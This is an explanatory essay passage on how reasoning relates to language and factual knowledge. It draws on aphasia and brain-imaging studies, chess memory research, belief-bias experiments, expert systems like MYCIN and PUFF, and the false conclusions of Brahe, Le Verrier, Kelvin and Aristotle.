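People learn many facts through language and often reason aloud, so reasoning may itself be a use of language. Kean and colleagues tested this with brain scans of 29 healthy adults. They first located each person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person read sentences with activity when they read strings of nonsense words. Between 17 and 23 of the participants then did each of three reasoning tasks.

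In the induction task, people saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to find the rule. For example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7, and 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8. The researchers compared activity while people looked for a rule with activity while they applied one they had been given. For the other tasks, they compared activity during hard and easy matrix puzzles, and during hard and easy deductions. An easy deduction is "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow." A harder one keeps the first premise but adds that the block is yellow, and concludes that it is not large.

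The language areas responded slightly more to finding a rule than to applying one, but the difference in their response to sentences and nonsense words was more than four times as big. They were active during all the deductions, as expected during reading, but did not respond reliably more to hard deductions or matrices than to easy ones. The multiple demand network responded strongly to induction and matrices but not to harder deductions, which engaged other frontal and parietal areas. Reasoning therefore seems to involve several systems.

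A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task without showing that the person needs it for the task. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both scored at or near chance on grammar tests and struggled to work out who had splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin." But S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age. On the matrix puzzles, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

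Even one clear case would show that adults can reason this way without much grammar, so two patients are enough. But both men had decades of normal language before their injuries, so the study doesn't show whether a child needs language to learn to reason. The patients also didn't do the verbal deductions, which they could not have read.

Language is distinct from factual knowledge. A person with aphasia may know what a dolphin is and still misunderstand a sentence about one, while people with semantic dementia can speak fluently and grammatically after forgetting what the words refer to. Kean and colleagues did not measure how many facts S.A. and G.S. knew, so their results separate reasoning only from language. The case for separating reasoning from knowledge rests on patients like E.T. and P.W.

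### Why the scores rise together

Healthy people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles. Psychologists have consistently found positive correlations between mental tests of all kinds, a pattern they call the "positive manifold".

Even when reasoning and knowledge are positively correlated, many people can be above average in one and below average in the other. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, people one standard deviation above the mean in reasoning would average half a standard deviation above the mean in knowledge. About 28% of them would know less than the average person.

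Cattell explained the correlation with investment theory, which holds that people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* quotes him as saying that this year's crystallized ability depends on last year's fluid ability and last year's interest in school work and abstract problems. The theory also explains why the correlation is imperfect, because a quick thinker who is bored at school will learn less than one who is interested.

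Evidence for the theory is mixed. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* says that large studies and meta-analyses clearly link fluid intelligence to how much students learn. But *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024) tested 341 German students twice, a year apart, and found that fluid intelligence at the start did not significantly predict gains in crystallized intelligence. A year may have been too short, or the sample too small, to detect a modest effect.

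Kievit and colleagues asked whether knowledge also improves reasoning. They gave vocabulary and matrix tests to 785 people aged 14 to 24 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Their model has two parts:

change in vocabulary = a constant + b₁ × starting vocabulary + c₁ × starting matrix score

change in matrix score = a constant + b₂ × starting matrix score + c₂ × starting vocabulary

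Investment theory predicts that c₁ is positive but doesn't require c₂ to be. If a single general ability drives both scores, neither should directly affect the other. A third theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another grow, so c₁ and c₂ should both be positive. The results favoured mutualism. People who started with better vocabularies improved more on matrices, and those who started with better matrix scores improved more in vocabulary. By one standard measure of fit, the mutualism model was about 20 million times as likely to be the best as the other two models.

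That enormous ratio compares how well the models fit, but the effects themselves were small. Starting vocabulary accounted for about 4% of the differences in matrix gains, and starting matrix scores for about 2% of the differences in vocabulary gains. The researchers also didn't change anyone's vocabulary to test whether reasoning would change. Kievit and colleagues suggest that words may help people break a puzzle into parts. They also suggest that a good vocabulary may get a student noticed and placed in harder classes, which would improve reasoning without any direct help from knowledge.

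### Learned habits in reasoning tests

Kievit and colleagues also suggest that matrix puzzles partly test strategies people have learned, not just fluid ability. This would help explain the Flynn effect, the large rise in intelligence test scores during the twentieth century, including scores on tests of fluid ability. The effect is named after James Flynn, who documented gains in 14 countries in 1987. A population's genes change far too slowly to explain such a large rise within a few generations, so changes in how people lived or learned must have caused most of it.

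Cattell had tried to remove such influences with a "culture-free" test, which Brown describes as using no words and teaching people what to do through worked examples. But when Cattell and his colleagues compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, they found that culture affected an existing test less than it affected his. They also listed familiarity with tests as one of the things that determine a person's score.

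The Flynn effect could mean that people became better at abstract reasoning in general, or only at the kind of puzzle in the tests. Either way, learning raised the scores, probably by giving people habits such as looking for a rule in each row and trying another if it fails. Knowing more capitals or dates does not help with a matrix puzzle. The Flynn effect is therefore stronger evidence that reasoning depends on procedural knowledge than that it depends on factual knowledge.

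### What the human evidence supports

The evidence from people best supports the claim that reasoning and factual knowledge depend on partly different areas of the brain. Otherwise, it is hard to explain how E.T. could lose the meanings of most words and still solve most of the puzzles. The separation is incomplete, since the area that stores concepts also seems to help form them. The puzzles were also about shapes, so they don't test reasoning in subjects where experts rely on what they know.

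Differences between individuals are weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge vary separately. People who score higher on reasoning tests tend to know more, but the scores don't predict knowledge reliably, and they are less reliable still when the people compared differ in age.

Human cases can't establish that either ability could exist without the other. Even E.T. knew enough to understand what a puzzle was and what the tester wanted. The patients had also learned to reason long before they fell ill, when their knowledge was still normal. Their puzzle scores are evidence that an adult can keep reasoning after losing a great deal of knowledge, but they don't show that someone could learn to reason without it.

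## Does good reasoning depend on knowing the subject?

Psychologists design matrix puzzles so that prior knowledge hardly helps. In chess, the rules are few and both players can see the whole board, but much of a master's advantage over a beginner comes from knowledge of the game that takes years to build up, rather than from thinking further ahead.

### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but the masters spent their time on better moves. De Groot also showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Only the masters could do this almost perfectly.

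In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They used middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. After looking at a position for five seconds, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. A better general memory would have helped the master with the random positions too.

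Chase and Simon's explanation is that people can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but an item can be a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces. A beginner sees each piece as a separate item, but a master may see a king and the pawns sheltering it as one, so five chunks can cover 20 pieces or more. In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognised four and got 83% of their pieces right, but he also got 79% right in the other five, so he wasn't just recalling whole games. Chase and Simon thought that recognising chunks also brings good moves to mind, so a master sees at a glance what once took slow deduction.

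Chess experts keep a small advantage in recalling random boards, although textbooks repeated the finding that they lose it. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master placed two pieces and the beginner three. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. Players with a lead of that size recalled about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.

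Gobet and Simon doubted that the extra piece reflected a better general memory. A random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and somebody who knows more patterns will spot more of them. A computer model that learned chunks from real games also recalled more of the random positions as it learned more chunks. Gobet and Simon added that the few studies of chess players' abilities outside chess had found no general superiority. So few studies could have missed a modest one.

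All these experiments measured memory rather than the choice of a move, so they are less direct evidence that chunks explain playing strength. A chunk is also more like a concept than a fact, because a player uses it to organise a position he has never seen before.

### Weak readers who knew baseball

In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) tested whether knowing a subject could make up for weaker general skill. They chose 64 American seventh and eighth graders, half good readers and half weak ones. Within each half, 16 pupils knew a lot about baseball and 16 knew little. All the pupils read a 625-word account of half an inning, in five parts. After each part, they re-enacted the play by moving wooden players around a model field, then retold it in words. At the end, they summarised the whole story.

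| Group | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) | Ideas in summary (out of 197) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high knowledge | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Weak readers, high knowledge | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers, low knowledge | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Weak readers, low knowledge | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Weak readers who knew baseball retold about two-thirds more of what they read than good readers who did not. Their knowledge may have helped because somebody who knows what a double play is can tell at once that two players are out, while somebody who doesn't must remember a string of puzzling events.

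People often cite the study to argue for teaching children more facts, but *Some context on context* (2020) warns that many know only a simplified version of it. Recht and Leslie tested eight measures together and found no significant effect of reading ability. But the good readers scored higher in every column of the table, whether or not they knew baseball. For the moves alone, or the retelling alone, the published averages imply a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Reading ability probably did matter, though much less than knowledge. Good readers included about 19 more ideas in the retelling than weaker readers did, while students who knew baseball well included about 64 more than those who didn't.

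Recht and Leslie did not randomly assign which pupils knew baseball well. Of the 32 who did, 22 were boys, compared with 10 of the 32 who did not, and the pupils who knew baseball may have been more interested in the story. Reading ability also differs from reasoning ability, but the study is good evidence that knowledge helps people follow a description, which they must do before they can reason about it. Language models have a similar difficulty using documents about an invented world.

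### When the conclusion is believable

Deduction should depend least on knowing the subject, because whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the argument. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested whether people judge arguments by form alone. They gave students short passages, told them to assume that everything in the passages was true, and asked whether a conclusion had to follow.

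One argument was that if no cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, because the cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes. Another argument, which is invalid, reached the same conclusion from the premises that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. Those premises could both be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. But everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, so the conclusion looks right.

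The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument in three experiments.

| Argument | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones. The bias persisted in the second experiment, where some students saw the premises without the surrounding passage, and in the third, where the instructions stressed that students should use only the information given.

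Students were still far more likely to accept an unbelievable conclusion if it followed from the premises. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for why logic matters more for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. People may check an argument only when they find its conclusion unbelievable. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and accept any believable conclusion that the premises allow.

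The students were inconsistent in ignoring their beliefs, rather than dividing neatly into logical and illogical people. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Whether they accepted or rejected one, about half accepted the other.

The students' habit is often sensible outside a laboratory. When a valid argument leads to an absurd conclusion, one of its premises is probably false, and most people have good reason to doubt the premise that no addictive things are cheap. A person who weighs a conclusion against everything else she knows is following Bayes' rule. This was a mistake in the experiment only because the students were told to assume the premises were true. They had difficulty setting aside knowledge that normally helps.

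### Farmers and white bears

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave logic problems to peasants in Central Asia who had never been to school. *The Making of Mind* describes how he told a 37-year-old villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there were. The villager replied that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that only someone who had been there could answer. "We always speak only of what we see," he said. People with some schooling gave the expected answer at once.

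Luria concluded that the unschooled peasants had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions. But he also wrote that they reasoned very well about matters of direct concern to them, and the same villager's answers to another problem suggest that he could make this kind of inference. Luria told him that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow in England. The villager said that if it was cold there, cotton would not grow, but that his people had never been anywhere and didn't know whether it was hot or cold. He reasoned correctly from the premise about cotton but would not take the premise about England on trust.

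He may have had other reasons to be careful. Cole (1976), in the foreword to Luria's book on the research, notes that the Soviet campaign to collectivise farming was then in full swing. Luria's team held long, friendly conversations in tea houses before introducing the problems, but they were still strangers asking people to vouch for things they had never seen.

*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* reports more direct evidence that the refusal was a habit rather than an inability. It describes an experiment with illiterate adults who had never been to school and adults who had attended only briefly. With little prompting, both groups answered from experience, much as Luria's villagers had. When the experimenters told them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers by what they had been told. The prompt made clear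 that their own experience was irrelevant, but it taught them no logic and no facts about the subject of the problem.

The experiment shows that people can lack the habit of reasoning from a stranger's premises and still have the ability. It can't show what any particular villager could have done, because its participants were not the people Luria met. Schools teach the habit constantly, for example by asking children how many apples an imaginary shopkeeper has left. This habit is procedural knowledge, and a test of reasoning can easily measure it by accident.

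### Expert systems

Computer scientists could remove the specialist knowledge from an expert system and see how well the remaining reasoning worked, which nobody can do with a doctor. Expert systems were programs from the 1970s and 1980s that gave specialist advice. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. Allen Newell's *Foreword* to a book on MYCIN calls the program a pure case of an expert system. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules in a "knowledge base", and a separate "inference engine" applied the rules to each patient.

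Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how a group at Stanford reused that engine to build a new program, PUFF. They replaced MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lung disease, which they got from a specialist in San Francisco. To reach a diagnosis, the engine works backwards from a possible disease, finding the rules that would establish it and checking their conditions against the patient's measurements.

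For example, under one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema if a patient has obstructed airways, lungs that transfer gas poorly, a total lung capacity at least 110% of the predicted value, and a share of air left after breathing out at least ten points above prediction. One patient met the first two conditions and had figures of 127% and 21 points for the other two, so PUFF reported signs of emphysema.

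On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the researchers required. Building it had taken less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference, so programs had to be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". In a 1971 paper, he and his colleagues had said much the same of people, writing that they solve problems well in their own speciality and poorly elsewhere, and that a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra.

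Since MYCIN and PUFF used the same engine, the difference in what they could diagnose must have come from their rules. For the same reason, comparing them can't show how much a better engine would have helped. The rules were also more than facts. Feigenbaum describes expert knowledge as mostly good guesses and good practice, and says that no textbook contained PUFF's rules. The specialist and the engineers had also done much of the reasoning beforehand, when they looked for gaps and contradictions in the rules and repaired them. PUFF kept knowledge and reasoning in separate parts, but it needed both to diagnose anyone.

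### Preparation and deliberation

Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* describes a trade-off that explains how both knowledge and reasoning can produce expert performance. A system can prepare, by storing answers in advance, or deliberate, by searching for an answer when it needs one. Different mixtures of preparation and deliberation can perform equally well.

If each chess position allows about 30 moves, a program with little knowledge beyond the rules must examine 30 × 30, or 900, positions to look one move ahead for each side. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 810,000 positions, and three means 729 million. If the program also has enough chess knowledge to discard all but the five best moves in each position, it can look three moves ahead for each side by examining only 5^6, or 15,625, positions. In an endgame for which it has a complete table, it doesn't need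 to search.

Fast calculation can also make up for missing knowledge. Hans Berliner, the master in Chase and Simon's experiment, later led the team that built the chess machine Hitech. It examined more than 100,000 positions a second, so it could play strongly without a human master's stock of patterns.

Deliberation can also turn into preparation. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) describes a program called Soar that does this automatically. When Soar has several options and its stored knowledge doesn't settle which to choose, it treats the choice as a new problem and searches for a solution. It then stores a rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result, so next time it can reach that result in one step instead of many. The rule leaves out features that played no part in the solution, so it can also apply in some new situations.

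According to investment theory, people similarly use fluid ability to acquire knowledge. If that is right, some of the knowledge that seems to replace reasoning is the product of earlier reasoning. Chess masters rely on patterns during a game, but they learned many of those patterns by working through positions slowly. They also got much of their knowledge from other people's games and books, so it includes the results of other people's reasoning.

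### What is left of general reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from comparisons in which knowledge varied a great deal and general reasoning either varied little or wasn't measured. Chess masters and beginners, for example, have similar short-term memories, and MYCIN and PUFF used the same inference engine, so it isn't surprising that knowledge explained most of the differences. These comparisons explain what makes somebody an expert in one subject rather than another, but they can't show that general reasoning contributes little.

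People clearly have some general reasoning ability that doesn't depend on knowing the subject. Unschooled adults could reason about a planet they knew nothing about, and when conclusions were unbelievable, Evans's students accepted about half of the valid arguments but rejected nearly all the invalid ones. But general reasoning is a poor substitute for expertise when time is short, because a reasoner who doesn't know which possibilities deserve attention has to consider far too many of them.

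More time or computing power can make up for missing knowledge only if the reasoner's information already determines the answer, as the rules of chess do. A longer search by PUFF could not have revealed that an unusually large lung capacity is a sign of emphysema, because somebody had to examine patients to find that out. Luria's villager was right that a person must either go to Novaya Zemlya or trust somebody else's word to know the colour of the bears there.

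## Why did great scientists reach false conclusions?

Astronomers must work out the distance to a star using what they can see from Earth. Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the late sixteenth century, tried to do this with the best measurements of his time and concluded that the Earth stands still. Urbain Le Verrier, Lord Kelvin and Aristotle also reached famous false conclusions. All four argued clearly enough for later readers to find the step that failed.

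### Brahe and the giant stars

In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth travels around the Sun. If it does, astronomers see the stars from opposite sides of the Earth's orbit in January and July. The stars should then seem to shift between the two dates, as a nearby tree shifts against distant hills when somebody walks past it. No astronomer at the time could see this shift, which is called annual parallax. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for it to be visible.

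Brahe thought this answer led to an absurdity. Graney (2011) reconstructs his calculation in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*. Brahe could fix a star's position to within about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree). For the stars to shift each year without his noticing, they had to be almost 7,000 times as far away as the Sun. He had also measured how wide the stars look. A typical bright star appeared two arcminutes across, compared with 31 for the Sun. A star that looks 2/31 as wide as the Sun from 7,000 times the distance must be about 450 times as wide. By the same calculation, even the faintest visible stars would be about 75 times as wide as the Sun.

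If the Earth stood still, the stars would show no yearly shift, and they could lie just beyond Saturn, about 12.5 times as far away as the Sun. A bright star would then be about 80% as wide as the Sun. Brahe therefore preferred a system in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. This system gives the same apparent positions for the Sun, Moon and planets as Copernicus's, so astronomers could not decide between the two by watching the planets.

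The Copernicans had no good reply to Brahe. Christoph Rothmann, a German astronomer, asked what was absurd about a star as wide as the Earth's orbit, since even that would be nothing beside an infinite God. Rothmann was right that giant stars are logically possible, and astronomers now know of some hundreds of times as wide as the Sun. But it would be very strange if every visible star were much larger than the Sun. Brahe had the better argument on this point, although Rothmann was right that the Earth orbits the Sun.

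Early telescopes did not settle the matter. In 1624 Galileo objected that stars look much smaller through a telescope than Brahe had thought. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) points out that a telescope also reveals shifts that are smaller by a similar factor, so if it still shows no shift, the stars must be further away. If they look ten times smaller but must be ten times further away, their calculated width stays the same. In 1651 the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus. According to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), he considered the argument from the sizes of the stars one of the few decisive ones.

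Brahe wrongly believed that the widths he measured were real. Stars are so far away that they are practically points, and the visible disc is an effect of optics. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks found evidence of this when he watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades. The Moon moves across the sky at about half an arcsecond a second (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). If Brahe's widths were right, it should have taken about two minutes to cover a mid-sized star, but each star vanished all at once. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured the parallax of a star. Its yearly shift was about a hundredth of the smallest shift Brahe could have noticed.

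Brahe could not have found the parallax by thinking more carefully about the same figures. More careful thought might have led him to test whether the stars' apparent widths were real by watching the Moon cover a bright star, which is sometimes visible without a telescope. Disproving the widths would have removed an argument against a moving Earth, but it would not have given him evidence that the Earth moves.

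### Le Verrier's two planets

The French mathematician Le Verrier used the same method twice, first to discover Neptune and then to predict a planet that does not exist. To find Neptune, he assumed that Newton's law of gravity was correct and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path. On 23 September 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position he had given them, as *The History of Astrometry* (2012) recounts.

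Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its orbit is an oval, and the point nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round because other planets pull on Mercury. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) gives the measured movement as 5,600 arcseconds a century and the Newtonian prediction as 5,557. The difference of 43 arcseconds is little more than a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier's own figure for the difference, published in 1859, was 38. According to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), adding that amount made his theory fit the observations so well that he could not doubt it. He suggested that a planet inside Mercury's orbit was responsible.

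In December a country doctor called Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, inspected his instruments and questioned him. In January 1860 Le Verrier reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He named the planet Vulcan and calculated that it was about a seventh as far from the Sun as the Earth is, with about a seventeenth of Mercury's mass. A planet with so little mass could have caused only a small part of the effect, so there would have had to be other bodies as well. Another astronomer, who had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same time as Lescarbault through a stronger telescope, said that no planet had crossed it.

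Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, and Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing it existed. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) reports that nobody has found anything resembling the planet he described. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the unexplained 43 arcseconds by changing the law of gravity.

Le Verrier had good reason to propose Vulcan. An unseen planet had recently explained a very similar anomaly, and astronomers could use the hypothesis to decide where to look. He could not have known from the form of the argument that it would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury. His confidence became harder to defend after repeated searches failed, especially since it relied so heavily on one doubtful sighting.

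Giving up Vulcan would not have led him to the right answer. Other astronomers considered that Newton's law might be slightly wrong. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016, rather than exactly 2. This accounts for Mercury's orbit, but it conflicted with later calculations of the Moon's. Even an astronomer who chose well between Vulcan and Hall's law would have chosen a false theory, because nobody had yet thought of the true one.

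### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted to put a limit on the Earth's age, though many geologists of his day set none. He pictured the Earth as a ball of solid rock that began at a uniform high temperature and cooled through its surface. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (England, Molnar and Richter, 2007) compares this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. The outer centimetre cools in about five minutes and the outer two centimetres in about twenty. As the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises more gently with depth, so a gentle rise means that the cooling began long ago.

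The mathematics of heat flow makes this exact. Let T be the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, and κ (kappa) the rate at which heat spreads through rock. The increase in temperature per foot of depth near the surface is then

G = T ÷ √(π × κ × age)

which rearranges to

age = T² ÷ (π × κ × G²)

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took 7,000°F as the temperature of melting rock (T). He estimated from mines and boreholes that the Earth gets hotter by about 1°F for every 50 feet of depth (G), and from measurements of rock near Edinburgh that its thermal diffusivity (κ) was about 400 square feet a year. Dividing T by G gives 350,000 feet, which squared is 122.5 billion square feet. Dividing that by π × 400, or about 1,257, gives a cooling time of 97.5 million years. Thomson rounded slightly differently and published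 98 million.

Kelvin knew his figures were rough. His formula squares both the starting temperature, T, and the rate at which temperature rises with depth, G. Raising T to 10,000°F doubles the age to about 200 million years. The lowest and highest measured values of G give ages of about 470 million and 9 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years, but the true age is about 4.5 billion, more than ten times his upper limit. Poor data cannot explain this gap, because England and colleagues calculate that his method gives only 24 to 96 million years even with the best modern values.

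A second argument made Kelvin more confident. The only plausible source he knew for the Sun's heat was gravity, which had released energy as the Sun's material fell together. That energy could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. Agreement between independent methods is usually good evidence, but here two different mistakes happened to give similar answers. The Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet, and the cooling argument had a separate fault.

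John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found that fault. In 1895 he wrote in *Nature* that it was hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's calculations, and examined the assumptions instead. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth was rigid and conducted heat equally well throughout. If heat moves more easily deep inside, the interior can keep supplying heat to the outer layers, so the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface can last far longer. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, reports that Perry multiplied Kelvin's estimate by 56 by assuming only that the interior conducts heat ten times as well as the crust. Perry also considered a solid shell over an interior that slowly churns, carrying heat upwards. With a shell 50 kilometres thick, the measurements fit any age up to two or three billion years.

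Perry argued that Kelvin could not set a maximum age for the Earth while other conditions inside the Earth were possible. He did not claim to know what those conditions were. Peter Guthrie Tait, a physicist and ally of Kelvin's, asked how anybody could choose between the two sets of assumptions without data. Perry replied that this was his point, since anyone who claimed to have set a limit had to prove it. Kelvin privately conceded that underground heat alone might allow four billion years, but insisted that the Sun still limited the Earth's age to a few tens of millions.

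Kelvin's public answer was a fair reply to the idea that the Earth's interior conducts heat better, but not to the idea that it flows. Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* printed his evidence that rock does not conduct heat better as it gets hotter. Basalt and marble hardly changed, while rock salt and quartz conducted worse. Experiments had also shown that rock melts at a much lower temperature than he had assumed, so he lowered his estimate of the Earth's age to around 24 million years. This was further from the truth, even though it used a more accurate melting temperature.

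Kelvin believed that the Earth's interior could not flow because the tides showed the planet to be as rigid as steel. Perry answered that something can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate this idea with a slab of shoemaker's wax that had corks underneath and bullets on top. After a year, the bullets had sunk through the solid wax and the corks had risen. He used the wax to illustrate the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled space, but never applied the idea to the Earth.

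England and colleagues show that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation changes almost nothing, although popular accounts blame his error on not knowing about it. In 100 million years, conduction can bring up heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, which contain about 5% of the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Radioactive heat matters much more if the interior flows, because flow carries deep heat to the surface. Perry's objection was therefore more fundamental, and he made it before anybody knew that radioactivity gives off heat.

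Many geologists had already suspected a mistake. In 1892 Archibald Geikie said that Kelvin's physical argument must contain a flaw, although he could not say where. But he would have accepted an age of 100 million years for the Earth, which is also far too low. Geologists had evidence from the rocks against Kelvin's lowest figures, but they could not work out the correct age from it.

### Aristotle and the two stones

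Aristotle's mistake seems easier to catch. He held that heavier bodies fall faster. In a passage quoted in *Falling Bodies*, he says that a body with twice the weight covers the same distance in half the time. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo tries to refute this without dropping anything. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of eight units and a small one at four, and somebody ties them together. The small stone should hold the large one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at more than eight, which is a contradiction. Galileo concluded that the two stones must fall at the same speed.

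Philosophers disagree about what this argument achieves. James Robert Brown thinks it is a rare case of learning a law of nature by reason alone, since it replaces one theory of falling with another without new observations. John Norton replies that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, and that any knowledge of the world in its conclusion must come from its premises. Tamar Gendler takes a position between them, arguing that a determined follower of Aristotle could escape the contradiction, for instance by denying that two stones on a string have a single weight or a single speed. In her view, imagining the stones makes such escapes look silly, while a list of premises would not.

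An example from electricity shows that Norton is right about the positive conclusion. Without gravity, two balls of equal mass could fall in an electric field that pulls charged objects downwards. If one had twice the charge of the other, it would accelerate twice as fast. Tied together, the pair would have three units of charge and two of mass, so its acceleration would be halfway between the two. There is no contradiction, because acceleration depends on charge per unit of mass rather than total charge. Gravity could have worked in a similar way, with gold falling faster than wood, and people had to do experiments to find out that it doesn't.

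The argument is still a good objection to the rule that speed depends on total weight. Two identical stones tied together with a thread weigh twice as much as one, but it is hard to believe that the thread would make them fall twice as fast. Anybody in ancient Greece could have noticed this without new instruments or facts.

Rovelli (2013), in *Aristotle's Physics*, argues that Aristotle deserves more credit, because he was describing things that move through air or water. A falling body speeds up until the resistance of the fluid balances its weight, and then falls at a steady speed. Newton's laws give that speed as

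v = c × √(W ÷ ρ)

where W is the body's weight, ρ (rho) is the density of the fluid and c depends on the body's size and shape. Heavier bodies do fall faster, and everything falls faster in a thinner fluid, as Aristotle said. He also said that shape matters. Galileo studied short falls of heavy objects, in which resistance has little time to act, but two balls of the same size and different weights dropped from an aeroplane would fall at noticeably different speeds.

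Rovelli's defence works better for the general pattern than for the exact rule. A ball four times as heavy as another of the same size falls twice as fast under the formula, rather than four times as fast. The rule also fails badly for stones that fall a few metres, as Philoponus pointed out in the sixth century. Aristotle also extended his rule to a vacuum, which he could not observe. He reasoned that if bodies fall faster in thinner fluids, they would fall infinitely fast in a vacuum, so a vacuum cannot exist. Rovelli compares this to modern theories that give infinite answers when physicists apply them outside the conditions where they work.

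### Four kinds of failure

| Scientist | What he took for granted | Kind of failure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahe | The stars' visible discs are real | Missing measurement | The Moon passing in front of stars; parallax in 1838 |
| Le Verrier | Newton's law is exact | Hypothesis nobody had thought of | General relativity in 1915 |
| Kelvin | The Earth is rigid and conducts heat evenly | False assumption | Perry's alternative model in 1895 |
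| Aristotle | Speed depends on weight, however bodies are joined | Unexamined inconsistency | Galileo's tied stones |

These categories help to separate the mistakes that better reasoning could have fixed from those it could not, though the cases do not fit them perfectly. Brahe also made a false assumption, and Kelvin's argument about the Sun failed because nobody had thought of fusion.

Reasoning alone can find an inconsistency, as Galileo's argument did. It can also identify a doubtful assumption and calculate how much depends on it. Perry did this without new measurements, although he could not prove that Earth's interior flows. Thinking of a hypothesis that nobody has considered is harder. A more inventive thinker might have found a better theory of gravity before 1915, since the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was already well known, but would still have had to test it against other evidence.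 Reasoning could not have determined the size of a parallax that nobody could measure.

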